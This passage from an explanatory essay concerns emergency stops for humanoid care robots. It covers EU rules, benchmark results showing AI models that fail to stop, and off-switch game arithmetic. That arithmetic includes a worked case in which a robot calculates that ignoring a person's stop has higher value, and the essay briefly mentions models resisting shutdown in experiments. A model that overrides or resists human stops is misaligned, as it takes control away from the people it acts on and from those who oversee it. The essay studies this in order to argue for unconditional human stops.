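The manual also prohibits people from intervening by hand while the robot is moving. The Haidilao employees did so anyway, as most people would when a machine is hitting a customer's table. Holding a humanoid is a poor way to stop it, because its balance control corrects for pushes and pulls. *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (OECD, 2026) reports a similar event, in which a humanoid kicked and punched after a customer pushed it and several staff had to restrain it. The report is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence, and the robot may have been flailing to stay upright rather than attacking.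 But people normally refuse contact by pushing, and doing so is dangerous if it makes the robot move more vigorously.

No injuries were reported at Haidilao, and the robot was not holding anyone. But the X2's preset actions include a handshake and a hug, even though AgiBot recommends keeping at least a metre clear around the robot during arm movements. A person being hugged would probably not be holding the controller. They could speak to the robot, but AgiBot gives voice commands the lowest priority, behind the controller and the app.

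### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027, requires machinery to have at least one emergency stop device so that people can avert actual or impending danger. It exempts portable hand-held and hand-guided machines, and machines on which an emergency stop would not lessen the risk because it would neither shorten the stopping time nor allow the special measures the risk requires. The maker of a humanoid that falls when it loses power would do better to design a stop that lessens the risk, such as one that makes the robot sit down, than to rely on the second exemption.

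Several other requirements bear on wireless and shared control:

- A failed wireless connection must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- People must be able to work the controls without hesitation, loss of time or ambiguity.
- Using one control position must lock out the others, except for their stop controls and emergency stops.
- The instructions must cover the means for "the immediate and gentle rescue of persons".

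The third of these would allow a ranking like AgiBot's for movement commands but not for stops. A resident's stop has to work even while someone with a higher-ranking control is steering the robot.

For autonomous mobile machinery, the Regulation adds, where relevant, a supervisory function that lets a person at a distance receive information from the machine and give it a few orders. A caption in Computer&AUTOMATION's *Forced to act* lists these orders as stopping the machine safely, restarting it, or moving it to a safe position. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's working area, directly or through cameras, and the machine must not operate while the supervisory function is inactive.

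It is unclear how much of this will apply to a robot like NEO. The Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment directives. A humanoid sold to fold laundry has a radio and does household work, so its maker could argue that it is an appliance and therefore exempt from the Regulation's duties on emergency stops and supervision. The exclusion makes much less sense for a machine that can walk up to somebody and take hold of them than it does for a toaster.

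### Can a remote supervisor's stop replace one in the room?

A remote supervisor is trained, knows the controls, and can act when the resident is asleep or confused. The extra delay is tolerable. If the video takes 0.2 seconds to arrive and the command takes 0.1 seconds to return, a supervisor who reacts in one second stops the robot after 1.3 seconds, not counting braking. At 250 mm per second, the arm travels 75 mm farther because of the 0.3-second transmission delay.

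Reliability is a bigger problem. If a home internet connection works 99.9% of the time, the supervisor's stop is unavailable at one moment in 1,000, compared with about one in 28,000 for the daily-tested button in the earlier calculation. Making the robot stop whenever it loses its connection to the supervisor would remove much of this risk, but it would also cause about nine hours of downtime a year, and some of those stops might happen while somebody is halfway out of bed.

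A remote supervisor's attention is harder to guarantee than the connection to the robot. A supervisor who watches ten homes in turn sees each one a tenth of the time. Under the Regulation, makers are to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, and watching a robot for rare mistakes requires roughly that. Even an attentive supervisor cannot see through a camera that a grip hurts.

The rules also suggest that a remote stop is a useful addition to a stop in the room but a poor substitute for it. The Regulation's general emergency stop duty still applies to machines with a supervisory function, because its first chapter of requirements covers all machinery within its scope. The IEC draft does not allow a wireless emergency stop to be the only one, although it is unclear whether that standard covers an operator who connects over the internet, where only the last few metres may be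 wireless. But none of these rules requires the stop in the room to be within reach of the person the robot is touching.

### The resident stops the robot and somebody else wants to restart it

Who decides whether a robot stops when the people involved disagree? Suppose an old man presses stop while a humanoid is helping him out of his armchair. His daughter, alerted by phone at work, wants the robot to carry on because he is due to take his tablets. The company's operator can see nothing wrong and wants to finish the session.

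| Question | What the rules settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Does his stop override their commands? | Yes, a stop has priority over a start | Whether "pause" in an app or a spoken "stop" counts |
| Who can reset it? | Normally somebody at the button he pressed, and the reset must not start the robot | Who may reset a stop given by app or voice |
| Who can start it again? | Only one control station at a time | Whether that is his, his daughter's or the company's |
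| Must he agree? | No rule requires it | Whether his refusal counts, and for how long |

A physical button gives him more power than the rules were meant to give him. If it latches, his daughter and the company cannot restart the robot until somebody in the room releases it. An app lacks this protection, because software can let anyone with the right account clear the stop. On the X2, pressing two buttons together both cancels the emergency stop and commands a posture. The manual describes that posture as sitting in one passage and standing in another, and the difference matters for the safety of anyone underneath the robot.

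If the Machinery Regulation covers the robot, the person at the controls must be able to make sure, before starting it, that nobody is in the danger zone, or the robot must be unable to start while somebody is there. Neither is possible when the robot's task is to hold him. In that case the robot must give a warning, and the people exposed must have time to leave or to prevent it from starting. He cannot leave the chair without help, so on a plain reading he needs a way to prevent the start. This is a stronger argument for a control within his reach than anything in the rules on emergency stops.

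When a person stops a robot that is touching them, a reasonable default would be that nobody restarts it until that person agrees or somebody in the room has checked on them. A daughter may have legal authority over her father's care, but she cannot tell from her office whether his arm is caught. If he has dementia and presses the stop button every few minutes, somebody will have to go to him each time under this default, and the robot may be of little use to him.

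Freeing a trapped person needs a different rule. If the robot has come down on the man's legs and he is alone, the company's operator may be the only person who can move it. It makes sense for the operator to wait for his agreement while he can answer. If he can't, the operator should be able to unblur the camera, lift the robot off him slowly, and then leave it stopped until somebody arrives.

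## Stopping a robot whose movements are chosen by an AI model

In the armchair dispute, three people wanted different things from one robot. On many newer robots, an AI model also chooses the movements, so whether the robot stops can depend on how the model responds to a request to stop.

### From images and words to motion

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and an instruction in words into motor commands. Many VLAs also use the current positions of the robot's joints. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a VLA that runs on a local device instead of a distant computer.

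Many VLAs produce their commands in short batches called action chunks. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes each action as a list of numbers, the last of which opens or closes the gripper while the others move the arm. The robot carries out the chunk, takes new pictures and runs the model again. If a chunk contains eight actions and the robot performs 20 a second, an instruction that arrives just after the chunk starts has no effect for 0.4 seconds. In that time, an arm moving at 250 mm per second travels 10 cm, unless something else interrupts the chunk.

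VLAs learn by imitating demonstrations. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each demonstration starts with an instruction and ends when the task is complete. Some developers also delete moments when the robot stands still. The training data then contain no examples of a robot being asked to hold still.

Larger systems add a second model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that talks to people and plans the steps of a task, and a VLA that turns each step into movement and can control a whole humanoid. Developers can stream video and audio straight into the reasoning model, which calls the VLA as a tool (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*).

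### Two ways to stop

Suppose a robot controlled by an AI model is helping a woman out of the bath and she wants it to stop. She can press a button wired to a safety circuit, or say "stop" and rely on the model to stop the robot.

| Stage | Button and safety circuit | Spoken "stop" through the model |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Her press opens a contact | A microphone has to pick up her voice |
| Interpretation | None needed | The reasoning model has to treat the word as an order to this robot |
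| Action | A safety controller cuts the power or starts a fixed stopping routine | The reasoning model has to halt the VLA, or the VLA has to produce commands that keep the robot still |
| Main weaknesses | She may be unable to reach it, and the stop may drop her | Noise, delay, misunderstanding, or a model that carries on with the task |

The circuit works whatever the model outputs. A VLA that has misread the scene may keep producing movement commands, but they no longer reach the motors. On a humanoid, a separate balance controller may have to keep running, but it should also stop acting on the VLA's commands.

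The two paths are independent only if they share no part that can disable both. Suppose the spoken stop fails once in 100 attempts and the button once in 28,000, the earlier figure for a button that somebody tests daily. If the failures are independent, both fail about once in 2.8 million attempts. But if both signals pass through one computer that is frozen 0.01% of the time, both fail at least once in 10,000 attempts. The feeding arm at the dinner table has a similar weakness, because its stop button plugs into a laptop.

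A safety circuit responds to a pressed button, a force or a broken light beam, so it misses other dangers, such as scalding bathwater. An AI model that recognised the steam could add protection, provided it could only trigger a stop and never prevent one.

A spoken stop can fail in more ways, because the model has to recognise the word and work out whom it was meant for. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids deliver food, collect laundry and bring residents water for their pills. In its lounge, "stop" could be meant for any of several robots or for another resident. A simple keyword detector connected to the safety circuit would remove the need to interpret the word. It would stop every robot in earshot, which is inconvenient but probably the better error if one of them is holding somebody.

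### How well models recognise physical danger

Google DeepMind has been testing its robot models on physical danger since 2025. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a benchmark for semantic safety, which concerns dangers that depend on what things are and what they mean to people. For example, handing hot coffee to a child is dangerous even if the movement is slow and gentle. The researchers also gave models written rules, called constitutions, and amended them automatically to improve the models' scores.

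*Gemini Robotics* (2025), the company's first technical report on the series, used ASIMOV to measure how often a model's "safe" or "unsafe" labels matched people's. The robotics model did about as well as the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash.

A robot also has to notice danger in time. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, therefore built a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0, with three parts:

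- 319 written scenarios based on reports from US hospitals
- 287 computer-generated videos, each lasting 5 to 10 seconds
- 164 images paired with a limit on what the robot may do, such as the most it can lift

On the written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. The top models scored only 74% when they judged how a proposed action would change the risk. They did worse still on the images. When asked to point to objects the robot could safely handle, models broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Smaller, faster models generally scored lower, which is a problem because a robot needs quick answers.

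For the videos, five people marked the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by 0.75 seconds on average, and an arm moving at 250 mm per second travels about 19 cm in that time. Its answer was within half a second of the marked moment in 56% of the videos. That figure overstates how often the model answered in time, because it includes answers up to half a second late, when a robot could no longer prevent the injury.

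Those models are more than a year old. On a different timing test, in which a model must find the exact video frame where something happens, Hansen and Xu report 91.3% accuracy for Gemini Robotics ER 2 and an average error of 0.96 seconds. An error of that size would matter to someone waiting for the robot to stop pouring. The two tests are not comparable, so these figures don't show whether timing has improved.

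Hansen and Xu also found that the model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume by itself once the area is clear. That is useful in a warehouse, but a robot that bathes people has to be near them, so it needs a different trigger for stopping. It would also be wrong for a robot to resume by itself after an emergency stop, which only a person may reset.

Google DeepMind presents the model as one safeguard among several. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes layers that include low-level physical systems for tasks such as collision avoidance. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that the feature for stopping near people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card for the newer reasoning model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and other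 areas where a malfunction could foreseeably injure somebody. Helping a woman out of the bath seems to fall under that ban, whether in a hospital or at home.

Parada describes another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe calls to the VLA and asks for human help when it is uncertain. Such refusals could prevent many dangerous movements from starting, but refusing a call is a different ability from stopping a movement on request.

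*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even current general-purpose models are far from reliable when they control a robot arm. It tested six models on 92 simulated tasks, 13 physical tasks, or both. Some tasks introduced a hazard partway through, such as a cat jumping into the laundry basket where the robot was about to drop a dumbbell. Without added safeguards, harm rates ranged from 9.06% for Gemini 4 Argon in simulation to 76.92% for Grok 4.7 on the physical arm. These rates included near misses, such as carrying a knife over somebody's hand. The physical figures are rough because each model had only 13 physical runs, but even 9% would be a very poor record for a safety function.

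### Whether models stop when they should

Jang and colleagues first tested whether a robot keeps still when nobody has asked it to do anything. They put six trained models in a simulated kitchen where ten tasks were possible and gave each model an empty instruction from 200 starting positions. The robot counted as still if it touched nothing, completed no task and kept its arm within 5 cm of where it began. None of the six models kept the robot still in any run. Five completed a task that nobody had requested in 30.5% to 94% of runs.

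The researchers then put "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction. This stopped none of the models, and three of them completed more unrequested tasks than before. The words affected which task the robot did but not whether it moved. The researchers tried only one wording, but a safety rule that works only in the right wording would be unreliable.

A check outside the model worked better. Before the first movement, a separate program ran the model once with the given instruction and once with an empty one. If the two sets of commands were nearly the same, it held the arm still. For five of the six models, the check held the arm in at least 96% of runs without a meaningful instruction and in no more than 5% of runs with one. For the sixth model, π0.5, it let through 34% of nonsense instructions and blocked 22% of real ones. Although the check runs outside the model, it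 still depends on the model's output, unlike a stop button.

Jang and colleagues also trained one model three times to hold still when it had no task. In 1,800 runs without a task, none of the three versions completed a task, but two often let the arm drift by 5 cm or more. That much drift matters far more when the robot is holding a fork to someone's lips than when its arm is over an empty table.

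All of these runs began with the robot at rest. *DeRail* (2026) describes what happens when the instruction changes after the robot has started. In one simulated setting, π0.5 completed the new task in 90% of runs when the change came at step 10, but in only 34.4% when it came at step 25. In a second setting, its success rate fell to 0.8% when the change came latest. The researchers had discarded any commands left over from the old instruction, so the model was generating the old movement again.

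They also trained a model on the instruction "remain still" and then gave it that instruction mid-task. The robot often failed to stop. If its gripper was already close to an object, it tended to go on and grasp the object. The researchers attribute this to the training data, in which a gripper next to an object is nearly always followed by a grasp, so the image influences the model more than the instruction does. If this also holds for robots that handle people, a spoken instruction to stop would be least reliable when the robot's hand is about to close on somebody's arm.

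Liu and colleagues studied models that had been retrained, using other researchers' methods, not to do a particular task. They let the original model begin the forbidden task and then handed control to the retrained one. Some retrained models never switched on a stove when they had control from the beginning, but did so in every run when they took over halfway. Others left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding. A test that only measures whether the robot finished the task would count the dropped bottle as a success for the retraining.

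In their own method, Liu and colleagues replaced every command in the demonstrations of the forbidden task with a command to keep the arm still and leave the gripper as it was. They trained the model on these altered demonstrations alongside its permitted tasks, so that it would not forget the permitted ones. After a takeover, the retrained model completed the forbidden task in 1.3% of runs, compared with 99.7% for the original model, and they recorded no drops. On the two sets of tasks where they compared versions of the method, the retrained model still succeeded at 96.9% and 93.1% of its permitted tasks.

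That is a good result for training, but a 1.3% failure rate is still about one failure in 77, compared with one in 28,000 for the tested button. The method also covers only simulated tasks, chosen in advance, for which holding still is a suitable response. The researchers first checked that it was suitable by running a scripted hold from points in the middle of each task. A designer of care robots could use the same check, though many tasks might fail it, because holding still is a poor response when the robot is gripping a person's wrist.

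These robot failures seem to come from gaps in the training data. In some experiments outside robotics, AI models have also resisted being shut down.

### The off-switch game

So far, the model's failures to stop have been mistakes. Should a more capable model be able to ignore the stop button if it predicts, perhaps correctly, that stopping would do harm?

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, presents a simple model in which a robot is unsure whether its next action would be good for a person. The robot can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

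Take some illustrative numbers. Acting is worth +2 to the person with probability 0.6 and −2.5 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is then worth, on average,

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−2.5) = 0.2

If the robot defers to a person who knows which case it is, she allows the good actions and stops the bad ones:

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2

Deferring to the person is worth six times as much because the person has information the robot lacks. A robot that is uncertain about its own actions therefore has a reason not to interfere with the switch.

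The rest of this example is an extension made here and does not come from the paper. Suppose the robot is holding the person, so that any stop costs 1, perhaps because it leaves her hanging in a sling. Deferring is now worth

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8

That is still much better than acting at once. But suppose she also stops half of the good actions by mistake:

0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.1

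Deferring is now worse than acting, so a robot that simply chose the option with the highest average value would ignore her. With these numbers, it would do this if she wrongly stopped more than a third of good actions.

The theory already accounts for human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and shows that this choice depends on only five statistics. But a real robot would have to estimate such quantities, and errors in its estimates can keep it moving when it should stop.

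For example, suppose the true chance that the action is good is 0.6, but the model estimates it at 0.95. The person wrongly stops one good action in ten, and a stop is still worth −1. The model calculates that acting is worth about 1.78 and deferring about 1.57, so it acts. Using the true chance, acting is worth 0.2 and deferring 0.62. A more overconfident model is more likely to act without deferring to the person who could correct it.

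A model can also misjudge which stops are mistakes. If a robot is lifting a woman smoothly and she stops it because her ribs hurt, a model that cannot detect the pain would record the stop as a mistake. After a few such stops, its records would support treating her stops as less reliable. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) concerns a version of the game in which the players cannot observe everything, which is closer to her situation.

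So the stop should not depend on the model's estimate of whether stopping is wise. The −0.1 is still worth taking seriously, because if the numbers are right, people really are worse off with the button. But there is a better remedy than letting the robot ignore it. If the designer can make stopping harmless, bringing its cost back to 0, deferring is worth

0.3 × 2 = 0.6

even when she stops half of the good actions by mistake. That is three times the value of acting at once, and she keeps full control of the button.

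### People decide that it stops, and a controller decides how

An unconditional stop is hardest to defend when cutting the robot's power would make it drop someone, such as a man it is holding between his bed and wheelchair. Some might take this as a reason to let the AI model decide whether to obey a stop command, since it can detect where he is.

The button can signal a separate controller to bring the robot to rest instead of cutting the power. The person pressing it decides that the task ends, and the controller could not override that decision. This controller would be much simpler than the VLA, with a small set of responses that engineers have tested beforehand. The Safe-Stop system described earlier is one attempt at such a controller for humanoids, although it too relies on learned parts.

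Stopping an industrial robot midway through an action can create new risks. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) therefore proposes in *Physical AI Safety* that engineers define approved exit states, the conditions in which a robot may end up after somebody withdraws its authorisation. Some plants already have such definitions, for instance in PackML and ISA-88, two standards for automated production, but engineers should check that they cover every case.

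The proposal also treats withdrawn authorisation as different from a fault or a hazard, because an action can be safe and still unauthorised. This distinction applies to the father described earlier, who does not want a robot to hold his elbow, even one that is working properly.

A care robot would need a way to end each kind of contact. The examples below show how this might work and where it has problems.

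| What the robot is doing | Possible exit | When that exit would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing a fork to somebody's mouth | Draw the fork back the way it came | The person has bitten down on it |
| Washing somebody's back | Lift the hand away and turn off the water | The person is leaning on the hand |
| Turning a patient in bed | Hold the patient, then lower them gently | The hold is what hurts |
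| Carrying hot tea past somebody | Stand still and keep the cup level | The person is falling against the robot |

In the first two rows, the controller could probably choose an exit using a force sensor. The last two rows are harder because if the controller needed the VLA to determine where the patient was or whether somebody was falling, the stop would depend on the model again. A sensible compromise is to let the model suggest an exit in advance, while the controller keeps a default that it can carry out using its own sensors if the suggestion is late or missing.

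Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing a system by withdrawing its authorisation at random moments and comparing what it does with the approved exit. This is a good test, but random timing can miss the most dangerous moments. Suppose moving a patient takes 60 seconds and the dangerous part, when the robot takes their weight, lasts two. Of 300 random stops, only about ten would fall within it. Even if all 300 succeeded, testers could conclude from those ten only that the failure rate during the dangerous part is below about 26%, at 95% confidence. They should therefore stop the robot far more often during that part, with a weighted dummy in place of the patient.

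Gill-Lakhowal also wants companies to record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors and who approved the exit. Recording who approved it is especially useful in care, because whoever approves a lifting robot's exit should have asked people who get lifted.

There may be no acceptable way to stop some actions once a robot has started them. In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose a rule for deciding whether a robot should be allowed to perform such actions at all. The robot must have a good success rate, but what it may do also depends on whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse or treat its effects, and keep those effects within bounds. In their example of repositioning a patient, a robot that fails these criteria must be restricted further, redesigned, or refused permission. They say the framework still needs to be tested in practice.

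Their rule handles the case of the man between bed and wheelchair better than a clever model would. If nobody can show a safe way to stop halfway, the robot should not start the transfer. This would rule out some useful robots for a while, and somebody who now waits an hour for a carer might reasonably prefer the risk.

Engineers who divide the work this way must also validate the controller, and there is little agreement on how to do it. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that standards lag behind the technology, with far more research on physical safety than on standardisation. Even so, engineers can test a controller with a dozen responses much more thoroughly than a model that can produce almost any movement.

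### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires something close to this division of labour. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. On a plain reading, a system would not comply if pressing the button made the robot drop a patient, or if the model could override the button.

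The Act has been in force since August 2024, but Article 14 does not yet bind makers of high-risk systems. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products, such as medical devices, that certain EU safety laws already cover. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but amendments in 2026 postponed them.

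Even then, many robots may fall outside Article 14. AI in a product generally counts as high-risk only if the product needs an assessment by an outside body and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. A maker that keeps the model out of every safety function, as it should, may therefore avoid Article 14. Other laws, such as the Machinery Regulation, could still require the robot to have an emergency stop.

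Article 14 also gives the stop to the people assigned to oversee the system. In a care home, the organisation using the robot would assign them, probably from its staff. In a private home nobody has to assign anyone, because that duty falls on deployers, and the Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. The woman in the bath would have her own stop only if the maker had treated her as one of the people overseeing the robot.
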